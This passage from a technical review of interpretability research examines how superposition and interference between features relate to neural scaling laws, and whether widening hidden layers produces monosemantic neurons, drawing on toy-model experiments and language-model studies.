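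### Overlaps between related features

The toy results above assume independent features. When features are correlated, as "snow" and "ski" are, interference between them can be constructive. In the extreme case, two features always occur together with equal strength and share one dimension, each with a direction of length 0.71. Each reading is then half of one feature plus half of the other, which is exactly the right value. The error is therefore zero, even though their squared overlap is 1, the worst possible value.

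Prieto and colleagues generalise this example. In a network without a ReLU, if the features vary together in at most $m$ independent ways, the interference on each feature is proportional to the feature itself and brings its reading up to the correct value. If they vary in more ways, the remaining error is the variance not captured by the $m$ most important ones. The benefit of extra width then depends on how quickly this variance falls as $m$ grows, rather than on the $1/m$ law. A network with a ReLU can use the correlations in the same way and also filter out part of the remaining error.

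Widening a network can also change which features overlap before it separates them. Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions arranged them in pairs of opposite directions, and networks with twelve gave every feature its own dimension. In their larger networks, trained on 10,000 words, related words formed distinct clusters at a width of 200 and weaker clusters at 800.

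The clusters at 800 dimensions became distinct again when the researchers added weight decay, which penalises large weights. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length around 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. Using correlations requires a total of only about $m$, so it incurs a smaller penalty. Weight decay can therefore preserve overlaps between related features at widths where the network would otherwise have reduced them.

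Correlations between features also make the pattern of overlaps more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten small networks per condition, trained from different random starts, with three features for every dimension. When the features were uncorrelated, the pairwise overlaps in one network correlated only weakly with those in another (0.17 to 0.18). When all the features were correlated, this figure rose to between 0.80 and 0.92.

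The mean squared overlap cannot distinguish such a pattern from an arbitrary one. *Spectral Superposition* gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate line. The mean squared overlap is 0.175, barely above the Welch bound of 0.167, but the individual squared overlaps are 0 between features from different games, 0.25 within the triangle and 1 between heads and tails.

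Language models may have some overlap that no amount of width removes. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* extends its argument to these models and notes that both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like". Training on such text pushes the directions of the two tokens together, and the researchers assume this leaves a small positive overlap that depends on the data, not the model's width.

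## Whether superposition explains why loss falls with model size

A language model's loss is the average negative log of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. When engineers add parameters, training text or compute, this loss falls along smooth curves that power laws fit well over several orders of magnitude. Researchers call these curves neural scaling laws. The best-known example comes from the Chinchilla models, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained in 2022. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the loss is approximately

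$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}} + L_0$$

The constant $L_0$ is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla results in 2024 and estimated $\alpha_N$ at about 0.35, so doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the first term. Scaling laws predict the loss of larger models well, but they don't explain why it follows a power law or why the exponent has this value.

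*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that interference between features is an important reason why loss falls with model size. If that is right, loss curves are evidence about how width affects superposition, and researchers can use them without first finding any features.

### From overlap to prediction error

The toy model's loss is a squared error, while a language model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers connect the two with a simplified case. Suppose that the next token is certain to be token $i$, and that the network's final activations point exactly along that token's row of the output matrix, $W_i$, scaled to length 1. The correct token then gets a score of $\lVert W_i\rVert$ and every other token $j$ gets $W_j \cdot \hat{W}_i$. The loss is

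$$L = \ln\Big[1 + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{\,W_j\cdot\hat{W}_i \,-\, \lVert W_i\rVert}\Big]$$

Overlaps raise the scores of some wrong tokens and lower those of others. These changes do not cancel, because the exponential function curves upwards. If two wrong tokens have overlaps of 0.2 and −0.2, their terms add up to $e^{0.2} + e^{-0.2} \approx 2.04$ instead of 2. The excess, 0.04, is half the sum of the squared overlaps. For small overlaps, the part of the loss that depends on width is therefore approximately

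$$L_m \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\lVert W_i\rVert}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(W_j\cdot\hat{W}_i\big)^2$$

With a fixed vocabulary, squared overlaps fall as $1/m$, and so does this part of the loss. The argument works only if the rows do not get longer as models widen, since longer rows would lower the loss by themselves. The researchers checked this in four model families and found that average row length depended little on model size.

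The calculation gives the rate at which the loss falls but not the size of the loss. It also starts from final activations that already point to the right token, so it leaves out any error the network makes in computing them.

### The fit to language models

To test the predicted rate, the researchers measured the loss of models from the same four families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four text collections. They fitted the formula

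$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_{\text{other}}$$

with the same $C$ and $\alpha_m$ for every model, but a separate $L_{\text{other}}$ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width removes 47% of the width-dependent loss, compared with 50% for an exponent of exactly 1.

Separate constants are reasonable, because the families differ in their tokenizers and training data. But these constants make up 16 of the fit's 18 parameters, and each is an extrapolation to infinite width. If a constant is too high, the loss left after subtracting it seems to fall too steeply, which raises the exponent. GPT-2 has only four sizes, so each of its four constants depends on four measurements.

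The second estimate comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which uses parameters instead of width. Leaving aside the token embeddings, a transformer with $\ell$ layers has about $12m^2\ell$ parameters. If engineers widen it without adding layers, $N$ grows as $m^2$. If they increase depth in proportion to width, $N$ grows as $m^3$. The Chinchilla models fall between these cases, with $N$ proportional to $m^{2.52}$, so

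$$N^{-0.35} \;\propto\; \big(m^{2.52}\big)^{-0.35} \;=\; m^{-0.88}$$

with an uncertainty of 0.06. Both estimates are close to 1, though each is about two standard errors below it.

Neither estimate isolates the effect of width. Along the Chinchilla series, a model with twice the width has about 5.7 times as many parameters and 1.4 times as many layers, so the exponent includes any benefit from the added layers.

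### Missing skills

The main rival account is that larger models have lower loss because they have learned things that smaller models haven't. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. If the $i$-th skill is needed with frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, a network that has learned the first $n$ skills has a remaining loss proportional to $n^{-(\alpha-1)}$, the same tail sum as for dropped features. If $n$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters, then $\alpha_N = \alpha - 1$.

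They confirmed this relationship on toy datasets. They also used language models' gradients to sort the models' predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies followed a power law consistent with the measured scaling exponent. This theory applies the long-tail view to loss, since it holds that each increase in model size adds rarer skills and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

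To match the Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, the tail exponent must be 1.35. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, a network trained on $D$ tokens learns a number of skills proportional to $D^{1/\alpha}$, so the loss should fall with data at an exponent of $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$, or 0.26. The original Chinchilla estimate for data was 0.28, but the reanalysis that produced the 0.35 put it at 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model also usually underestimates the exponent for training time.

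*Physics of Skill Learning* also points out that at $\alpha = 1$ the quantization model gives a parameter exponent of zero, which clearly disagrees with observation. Token frequencies have an exponent close to 1, so the skills cannot just be tokens. Skill frequencies would have to fall faster than token frequencies. This is possible, since one skill, such as closing a bracket, can help predict text in many contexts.

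Researchers still use the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a law in which the number of parameters and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many skills a model learns. Training repeatedly on the same text does not teach the model rare skills that the text lacks.

### Averaged noise

Loss can also fall as $1/m$ without any interference. If $k$ parts of a network each estimate the same quantity, with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the average of their estimates has an error variance of $\sigma^2/k$. If the number of these redundant parts grows in proportion to the network's width $m$, this variance falls as $1/m$.

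*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* cites a 2024 model of this kind by Song and colleagues, and work by Bahri and colleagues deriving a $1/m$ law for networks that widen while the dataset stays fixed. It argues that these results apply mainly to networks with more capacity than their data require, whereas language models have far more features than dimensions. This is a reason to doubt the averaging account for language models, but it does not rule it out, because a network can be short of dimensions for rare features and still process common ones redundantly.

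### What each account predicts

The three accounts differ in how the loss should respond to feature frequencies. The table gives the share of the width-dependent loss that doubling the width would remove. The figures for interference come from the rule observed in strongly superposed toy networks, and those for missing features are based on the assumption of one feature per dimension.

| Tail exponent $\alpha$ | Interference | Missing features | Averaged noise |
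|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |

If the network represents one feature per dimension, the measured 47% seems to rule out missing features as the explanation unless $\alpha$ is about 1.9. If the number of skills instead grows with the number of parameters, as in the quantization model, a tail exponent of 1.36 gives exactly the measured width exponent of 0.91. All three accounts can therefore match the language models, and as Shi and colleagues point out, the measurements do not identify what causes the loss to fall across the whole network.

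Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. One such test would be to train language models on texts with different frequency tails. The missing-features account predicts that the exponent would change, while the other two predict that it would stay near 1 as long as the tail is not too steep.

Researchers could separate interference from noise averaged over redundant parts by varying how many features are active at once. In the toy networks, loss from interference rose with that number, whereas there is no obvious reason for the noise to depend on it. Researchers can vary the number on its own in toy networks because they generate the data. In a language model, changing the text to alter one statistic would probably alter many others.

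### Tokens in place of features

The evidence from language models concerns tokens. Every token has a direction in the output matrix, so missing tokens can't explain why smaller models have higher loss. This supports interference as the explanation, at least for the last step of the computation. Smaller models may still lack concepts or skills in their earlier layers.

Tokens are also an easy case for the $1/m$ law. A space of width $m$ can hold at most about $m^2/2$ directions with equal overlaps, so a width of about 320 is enough for 50,000 tokens. The 12 million working latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would need about 4,900 dimensions, and a billion concepts about 45,000. The toy networks kept an exponent near 1 even beyond this limit, as long as $\alpha$ was below 1.5, but their training rule prevented them from dropping rare features. A language model may drop them,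 and part of its loss would then come from missing features.

### Width and depth together

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* acknowledges that its fit combines width and depth. It treats the size-dependent loss as the sum of two parts, one from representing features in $m$ dimensions and one from processing them in $\ell$ layers. If engineers choose close to the best combination of width and depth for each model size, the two parts should be of similar magnitude, and the total would still look roughly like $1/m$. Interference could therefore produce the observed curve even though depth also changes. But this argument assumes the $1/m$ law for width, so the fit to the total loss is not a separate test of that law.

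*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) examined the depth part and found that loss in language models is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Most layers make similar small updates to the activations, and the paper argues that these layers reduce error by averaging. It rejects the idea that each added layer handles a new level of abstraction, although groups of layers may still have different roles. It can't rule out other mechanisms that would give the same law. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) objects that this account doesn't explain why the layers behave alike.

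The same research group thus proposes averaging to explain how depth lowers loss, but prefers interference as the explanation for width. If redundant layers can average away each other's errors, redundant neurons or attention heads within a layer might do so too, which makes the noise account of width harder to dismiss.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine these results into one formula:

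$$L = L_0 + \frac{C_1}{m} + \frac{C_2}{\ell} + \frac{C_3}{\tau^{1/3}}$$

Here $\tau$ is training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate. They argue that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and architectures, and that feature frequencies mainly change the coefficients $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$. If they are right, a longer tail would raise the loss at every width without changing how fast it falls.

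The formula also gives a best shape for each number of parameters. Since $N$ is proportional to $m^2\ell$, a 1% increase in width uses as many parameters as a 2% increase in depth. At the best shape, neither exchange lowers the loss, so the width term must be twice the depth term. Width and depth then both grow as $N^{1/3}$, and the size-dependent loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$, close to the measured exponent of 0.35. (The quantization model gives the same exponent if $\alpha = 4/3$.)

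This may explain why the fitted width exponents are slightly below 1. In the Chinchilla series, depth grows as about $m^{0.52}$, so a depth term proportional to $1/\ell$ falls as $m^{-0.52}$. With the width term twice as large as the depth term, the total falls at a combined rate of

$$\frac{2\times 1 + 1\times 0.52}{3} = 0.84$$

which is within the uncertainty of the 0.88 inferred from Chinchilla. Other pairs of exponents could give a similar total, so this agreement is only weak support.

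Liu and Gore tried to separate the terms directly. For Pythia, they first estimated the loss each model would reach with unlimited training, then fitted the width coefficient, the depth coefficient and the constant to the six largest models. Fitting three unknowns to six measurements is a weak test, and Liu and Gore call the evidence on width and depth less conclusive than that on training time. The Chinchilla data include more model shapes and also fit the formula well. In both cases they fixed the exponents in advance, though they report that fits with free exponents also work.

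The effects of width and depth are hard to tell apart because engineers seldom build models with unusual shapes. In the Farseer models, which Liu and Gore also examined, width and depth are exactly proportional, so no analysis of their losses can separate the width and depth terms. A better test would train models of equal depth at many widths, each for long enough that training time no longer matters.

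The formula also limits how much of the loss could come from interference. When engineers divide a compute budget optimally between model size and training data, the training, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1. Even if interference causes the whole width term, it accounts for only a third of the loss that more compute could remove.

### Evidence from unusual shapes

In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with 152 combinations of depth, width and other settings at twelve parameter budgets between 0.3 million and 50 million. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest budget to 40 at the largest. In a fit to all the models, the best depth grew as the 0.46 power of the parameter count, which implies that width grew only as the 0.27 power.

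This disagrees with the equal growth implied by inverse laws for both width and depth. If each term were a power law, the fitted shapes would mean loss falls about 1.7 times as steeply with width as with depth. But Sun and colleagues caution that their exponents don't separate errors of representation from errors of processing. They also didn't tune training separately for each depth, and a trend in models this small may not continue in larger ones.

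Their models read text as bytes, so the vocabulary has only 256 entries. Once a model is wider than 256 dimensions, its output matrix can give each token its own dimension, and overlap between tokens cannot explain any further benefit of width. By the usual parameter formula, the best model at 50 million parameters was about 320 dimensions wide. Widening byte-level models well past this point at fixed depth could show whether features other than tokens produce the same $1/m$ law.

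Sun and colleagues mainly studied what they call gradient superposition. For each trained model, they computed a number $F$ that is large when the outputs respond strongly to small changes in the input and these responses are concentrated in a few directions. Among the best models at each parameter budget, lower loss went with lower $F$ (correlation 0.97). Among models with the same budget, the correlation was at least 0.95 for every budget of 10 million parameters or more, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million.

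This association does not show that less overlap between features caused the lower loss. $F$ measures the sensitivity of the whole network and does not count or locate features. In a toy network with 1,000 features and two dimensions, $F$ and the error both fell as the training set grew from 500 examples to 40,000. But at 40,000 the network did no better than always guessing the average input, which would give an $F$ of zero. $F$ can therefore fall because a network has stopped responding to its features, rather than because it represents them with less overlap.

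### Equal loss with unequal sharing

Katta (2024) also draws on the small effect of shape on loss in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*. The paper argues that, if scaling laws hold, superposition cannot be a complete theory of how networks represent features if features are also universal, meaning that two models with the same training data and performance learn identical features. An earlier version appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Scaling Laws and Superposition* (2024).

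In this argument, two models have the same number of parameters, but one is twice as wide as the other and a quarter as deep, so their ratios of width to depth differ by a factor of eight. Scaling laws predict about the same loss for both, so universality implies that they have the same features, even though the wider model has twice as many dimensions per layer to hold them. If both models held as many features as superposition allows, their numbers of features would differ.

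Readers objected to several of these steps. Different networks can reach the same low loss in different ways, so strict universality is doubtful. Nobody knows the right number of features, since sparse autoencoders of different sizes all give usable results. The assumption that models operate near their maximum capacity is also questionable, and the reply to this objection conceded that no evidence from real models was known to support it.

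The formula from Liu and Gore also suggests that two models can store the same features and reach almost the same loss with very different amounts of overlap. Suppose that the best shape for a given number of parameters has a width loss of 2 units and a depth loss of 1. A model narrower than this by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and twice as deep has losses of 2.8 and 0.5, for a total of 3.3. A model wider by the same factor and half as deep has losses of 1.4 and 2, for a total of 3.4, although it has half the interference of the narrower model. Total loss is therefore a poor guide to which model has less interference.

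### Learning rare features in parallel

Superposition may also affect how fast loss falls during training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a toy network to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed factor. Feature frequencies fell as $1/i^{\alpha}$ and the factors as $1/i^{b}$. Without superposition, the network learned frequent features first, and its loss fell with training time $t$ as a power law with exponent

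$$\frac{\alpha + 2b - 1}{\alpha}$$

For $\alpha = 1.1$ and $b = 0$, the exponent is only 0.09 because rare features take so long to learn. Chen and colleagues then compressed the features into 512 or fewer dimensions through random, overlapping directions. The exponent rose to about 1 for every combination of frequencies and factors they tried. With compression, the network learned rare and frequent features at similar rates because each adjustable weight affected a mixture of both.

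The two networks differed in more than the amount of superposition. Only the compressed network had a ReLU and biases, and the exponent of 1 appeared only when these were included. The random directions also all had length 1, so the network could not begin by ignoring rare features. When the researchers let training adjust the directions, the exponent stayed near 1, but they have no explanation for its value.

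After training levelled off, the remaining loss fell as width to the power −1.30 ± 0.01. Chen and colleagues call this consistent with the inverse-width law, but it is clearly steeper than that law's exponent of −1. Part of the difference may arise because the widest networks had half as many dimensions as features, and interference must disappear when the two numbers are equal.

The result for training time does not apply directly to language models. According to Liu and Gore, the loss of language models falls with training time as a power law with an exponent of about one third, which they attribute to the softmax function that converts scores into probabilities. They also conclude that further training on repeated text can keep lowering the loss if the text is diverse enough. The quantization model predicts less benefit from repetition, because repeated text contains no new rare skills.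 Experiments on repeated data could therefore help decide between the accounts, though they would not measure the effect of width.

### What the causes of loss imply for width

If the width-dependent loss comes from interference, widening a model reduces the harm from features sharing dimensions, but they still share them. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need at least 50,000 dimensions to give each token its own. Doing the same for the much larger number of concepts inside a model would require widths far beyond any in use.

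If the loss comes from missing features, a wider model uses its added dimensions for rarer features, and the features a smaller model already represented do not necessarily become easier to read. The smooth fall in loss would then mean that the tail still contains useful features at the largest sizes tested, and new features should keep filling added width as long as the power law continues. If the loss comes from averaged noise, its fall is not evidence about superposition either way.

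Both causes may be present in a real model. The narrow toy networks of Guo and colleagues dropped some features and stored the others in superposition, so widening the networks reduced both the error from missing features and the error from interference. In language models, interference is the better explanation for tokens, because every token is represented in the output matrix. For rare concepts in the earlier layers, both explanations predict a falling loss.

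## Whether adding neurons produces monosemantic neurons

Researchers can't tell from a falling loss whether each neuron corresponds to a single feature. Whether it does depends partly on $k$, the number of neurons in the hidden layers. If neurons are polysemantic because features outnumber them, a layer with more neurons than features should be able to represent each feature with its own neuron. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, using artificial data with known features.

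### Decoding 512 features from 64 dimensions

Each input in their main task starts as a list $f$ of 512 feature values. A value is zero with probability 63/64 and otherwise lies between 0 and 1, so eight features are active on average. A fixed random matrix $P$ compresses the list into 64 numbers, from which the network tries to recover the original 512:

$$y = L_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(L_1 P f + b)$$

The matrix $L_1$ feeds the 64 numbers into $k$ neurons, $b$ holds their biases, and $L_2$ turns their activations into 512 outputs. Training changes $L_1$, $L_2$ and $b$ but not $P$. The input therefore holds eight features per dimension regardless of the number of neurons, much as a crowded residual stream might feed hidden layers of different sizes.

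To score a trained network, Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time at full strength. If $h_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ when only feature $j$ is on, the neuron's monosemanticity is

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(0,\,h_{ij})}$$

A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two scores 0.5. A neuron counted as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999. The threshold is arbitrary, but many neurons scored almost exactly 1.

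This score ignores combinations of features. In one trained network, a monosemantic neuron began to respond when its feature's value passed about 0.4. With eight features active, interference on a feature's reading has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so interference alone would pass 0.4 on roughly 2% of inputs. The feature itself passes 0.4 on about 1%. By this rough estimate, a neuron with a perfect score responds to combinations of other features at least as often as to its own feature, although usually more weakly.

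### More neurons than features

Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with neuron counts from 16 to well above 512. Biases started near zero in some networks and near −1 in others. In the networks whose biases started near −1, larger layers had more monosemantic neurons throughout the range. The loss fell as the layer grew until there were about as many neurons as features. Beyond that point, the loss hardly changed, and adding neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones.

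The share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked in the layer with 512 neurons, one per feature, and was lower in larger layers. The researchers suspect that the largest networks needed more training, which may partly explain the decline.

Layers with fewer neurons than features are closer to what the long-tail view predicts for language. When the biases in these layers started out negative, a large fraction of the neurons were already monosemantic, while others responded to many features. This did not happen when the biases started near zero.

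Jermyn and colleagues conclude that networks can become more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when features outnumber neurons. Their comparison of two starting points supports this only for the smaller layers. Both gave the same loss from 16 to 128 neurons. At 256, 384 and 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss, and above 512 they had lower loss. The paper tentatively suggests that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons for its task.

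### The same loss with different neurons

Having more neurons than features did not guarantee monosemantic neurons. Jermyn and colleagues trained several networks with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. All the networks reached the same loss, but those trained with high learning rates had many more monosemantic neurons than those trained with low ones, whose neurons were mostly polysemantic. Many of these polysemantic neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

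In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two, for a total of 513 monosemantic neurons. The remaining four features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. About 99% of the features therefore had at least one monosemantic neuron, but only half of the neurons were monosemantic, and the other half were hard to interpret.

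The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which filter out weak interference as in the earlier toy model, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried starting the biases at −1. No neuron fires at that value, so the gradients are zero and training can't begin. To fix this, they applied weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire, and switched it off halfway through training. Networks trained this way had similar numbers of monosemantic neurons at every learning rate, and losses comparable to those of the earlier networks.

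The method was less reliable on a harder task, in which networks with 2,048 neurons had to output the absolute values of features that could be positive or negative. Several networks remained largely polysemantic despite the negative start, unless the researchers also used a higher learning rate or slower decay. The more monosemantic networks had lower losses on this task. Extra neurons therefore make a monosemantic solution possible, but training may settle on a polysemantic one even when the monosemantic one is better.

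### Neurons that remain polysemantic

Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of neurons that responded to a large share of the features. With 64 input dimensions and negative initial biases, exactly 65 neurons had positive biases, whatever the learning rate. With 32 dimensions there were 33 such neurons, and with 128 there were 130. The size of the group therefore depends on the number of input dimensions.

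Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together compute an almost linear function that raises each output slightly in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. This helps because a weak signal might be a real feature, so the best guess is slightly above zero, whereas a monosemantic neuron with a negative bias gives exactly zero. A linear function of 64 numbers can have at most 64 independent components, which explains why the network uses about 64 neurons to compute it. The researchers don't know why the network always uses slightly more.

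Any features these polysemantic neurons store also have neurons of their own, and adding more neurons would not remove the polysemantic ones. Their share of the layer shrinks as the layer widens, though, from 13% of 512 neurons to 6% of 1,024.

Some features also had more than one neuron. A single ReLU neuron can bend the output only once. The network uses that bend to keep the output flat for weak signals, which leaves one straight line to fit all the strong ones. With two neurons, the output can stay flat for weak signals, rise steeply over a middle range, and then follow the true value closely. Some of the neurons beyond one per feature therefore make the output more accurate for features the network already represents.

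### Crowded inputs and rare features

The number of features active at once limits how much adding neurons can help. Jermyn and colleagues kept 1,024 neurons and 64 input dimensions and made the features more frequent. Monosemantic neurons began to disappear when about 16 features were active per input, and almost none remained at about 128. The layer still had two neurons for every feature, but it could no longer separate the features in its input. The formula for the critical width in Guo and colleagues' toy model, $E\ln(n/E)$, gives 55 dimensions for 16 active features out of 512, close to the 64 in this network. The two networks do different tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck. But it suggests that adding neurons to a block helps little if the residual stream that feeds it has too many active features to separate.

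When features were very rare, the networks learned them so slowly that the biases decayed most of the way to zero before the networks had learned much. These networks ended up with fewer monosemantic neurons. Slower bias decay produced more of them but required longer training.

In another series of experiments, feature frequencies were proportional to $1/i^{1.1}$, which falls off at close to the rate measured for tokens. Larger layers again had more monosemantic neurons. In the largest layers, the number kept rising during training long after the loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the networks were still learning the rarest features, each of which gained a neuron but barely changed the loss. If so, a researcher who stopped training when the loss levelled off would underestimate how many features could have their own neurons.

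However, even the rarest features in this series were far more common than many concepts in language. With 512 features, the most frequent is about 950 times as common as the least frequent, but the least frequent would still be active on roughly one input in 600, or about a dozen times in every batch of 8,192 examples.

Every network in the paper also had a finite list of features. Beyond 512 neurons, a network had no new features to represent, so it could use added neurons to separate or refine those it already had. On the long-tail view, language never runs out of new features. If that is right, the results from layers with fewer than 512 neurons are the better guide, and they suggest that added neurons would give more features their own neurons while many others continued to share.

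### Collisions at the start of training

Features may also share neurons by chance, even when neurons greatly outnumber them. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) list causes of polysemantic neurons other than a shortage of neurons, including regularisation and neural noise. Their earlier forum post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how random starting weights can also make neurons polysemantic.

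Before training, each feature happens to be slightly more correlated with one neuron than with the others. If training makes each feature concentrate on a single neuron, the one with this early lead usually wins. Two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, may start with the same leading neuron. With $n$ features and $k$ neurons, any given pair does so with probability $1/k$, so the expected number of collisions is

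$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{k} \;\approx\; \frac{n^2}{2k}$$

The post studies a network like the toy model of Elhage and colleagues but without biases, and with a penalty on the sum of the absolute hidden activations. Training uses one active feature at a time. The error on feature $i$ pushes each of its weights up in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty pushes every weight down by the same amount, $\lambda$. Ignoring constant factors, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above

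$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2}$$

As the feature's direction approaches length 1, this threshold rises and eliminates larger and larger weights until only one remains.

The outcome of a collision depends on the signs of the two weights. If two features have weights of the same sign on the shared neuron, each produces a false reading of the other. Training then shrinks one or both weights, and the displaced features must use other neurons. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the false readings, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension, so the features continue to share the neuron. About half of the collisions should have opposite signs, which gives roughly $n^2/4k$ polysemantic neurons. In the post's experiments, the number of polysemantic neurons followed this trend, and the predicted constant was fairly accurate.

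For 512 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 1,024. (These are unrelated to the 65 neurons found by Jermyn and colleagues, which respond to many features and whose number depends on the input width.) The expected number falls to one only at about 65,000 neurons. The number of neurons needed to eliminate chance collisions therefore grows as the square of the number of features, as the post emphasises. But the share of features affected falls much sooner. The chance that a feature shares its neuron in this way is about $n/2k$, which is 5% with ten neurons per feature and 0.5% with a hundred.

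It is uncertain whether such collisions survive in realistic networks. One reader objected that the training data never contain two active features at once, so a shared neuron never causes an error. He expected polysemanticity to fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were sometimes active together. A respondent said that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that somebody should measure the effect. The objection is weakest for rare features, which are almost never active together.

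The hidden layer in this experiment also has no ReLU, so a neuron can represent one feature with positive values and another with negative ones. A ReLU neuron can't do this, which may be one reason nearly every feature had its own neuron in Jermyn and colleagues' best network. The post suggests that two features could still share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and later layers can use the context to tell them apart.

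If chance collisions are common, engineers might be able to remove them without making the layer much larger. The post proposes copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training briefly, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. It does not report a test of this method.

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) describe another case in which neurons are plentiful but many remain mixed. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on data from 25 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the output, so there were more than 160 neurons per cluster. With ReLU neurons, about 16% of the active neurons had weights closely aligned with a single cluster. About two thirds of these, or roughly one in ten active neurons, were also monosemantic by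 the loose standard that more than half of a neuron's squared activation came from its own cluster.

The type of neuron made a large difference. With ReGLU neurons, which multiply a ReLU's output by a second linear function of the input, about 42% of active neurons passed both tests. The networks used only about 400 ReGLU neurons, compared with nearly 3,900 ReLU neurons. Abedsoltan and colleagues did not vary the layer's size in these comparisons, so their results show that most of a layer can be polysemantic even when it has ample neurons, but not how the share of monosemantic neurons changes as neurons are added.

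### Comparisons between language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues fitted sparse probes, which use at most a few neurons to detect a feature, to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found apparently monosemantic neurons for the language of a text in the smallest model and for computer code in a model with 1 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter model also stored many compound words in superposition in its early layers. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, summarises their work as showing that early layers store many features in superposition while middle layers have dedicated neurons for high-level features.

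Gurnee and colleagues also compared the best single neuron for each feature across model sizes, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of neuron count because larger Pythia models also have more layers and wider residual streams. Findings on how monosemanticity relates to model quality conflict. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity.

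### Varying only the hidden layer

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) varied the width of the hidden layers in a small language model while keeping the rest fixed. They trained eight-layer models to predict the text of chess games, where the board position provides a known set of features. The residual stream had 512 dimensions, and the hidden layers had 2, 4, 8 or 16 times as many neurons. For each board property, they found the neuron that detected it best. They then averaged these neurons' F1 scores, which combine the share of occurrences a neuron catches with the share of its detections that are correct.

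The average rose with neuron count and reached 0.53 with 8,192 neurons. For the same number of added parameters, adding neurons raised the average more than widening the whole model did. A sparse autoencoder trained on the model with 2,048 neurons scored 0.45.

However, taking the best neuron for each property favors larger layers, because the best match tends to improve with more neurons to choose from, even if the typical neuron is no more monosemantic. The comparison with the autoencoder has the same problem, since the autoencoder had 4,096 latents, half as many as the largest layer had neurons. A neuron can also detect one board property well while responding to other things that the score doesn't measure. The experiment therefore shows that more board properties had a good detector, but not that neurons became monosemantic.

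Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoid the selection problem by testing neurons chosen at random. They trained five-layer models with a 256-dimensional residual stream on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The models shared a data order and random seed. For each of 100 neurons per model, GPT-4o-mini described the contexts that activated the neuron most strongly, then used that description to sort 20 other examples by whether the neuron was active or silent. The score is the share sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

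| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| 8,192 | 8 per token | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

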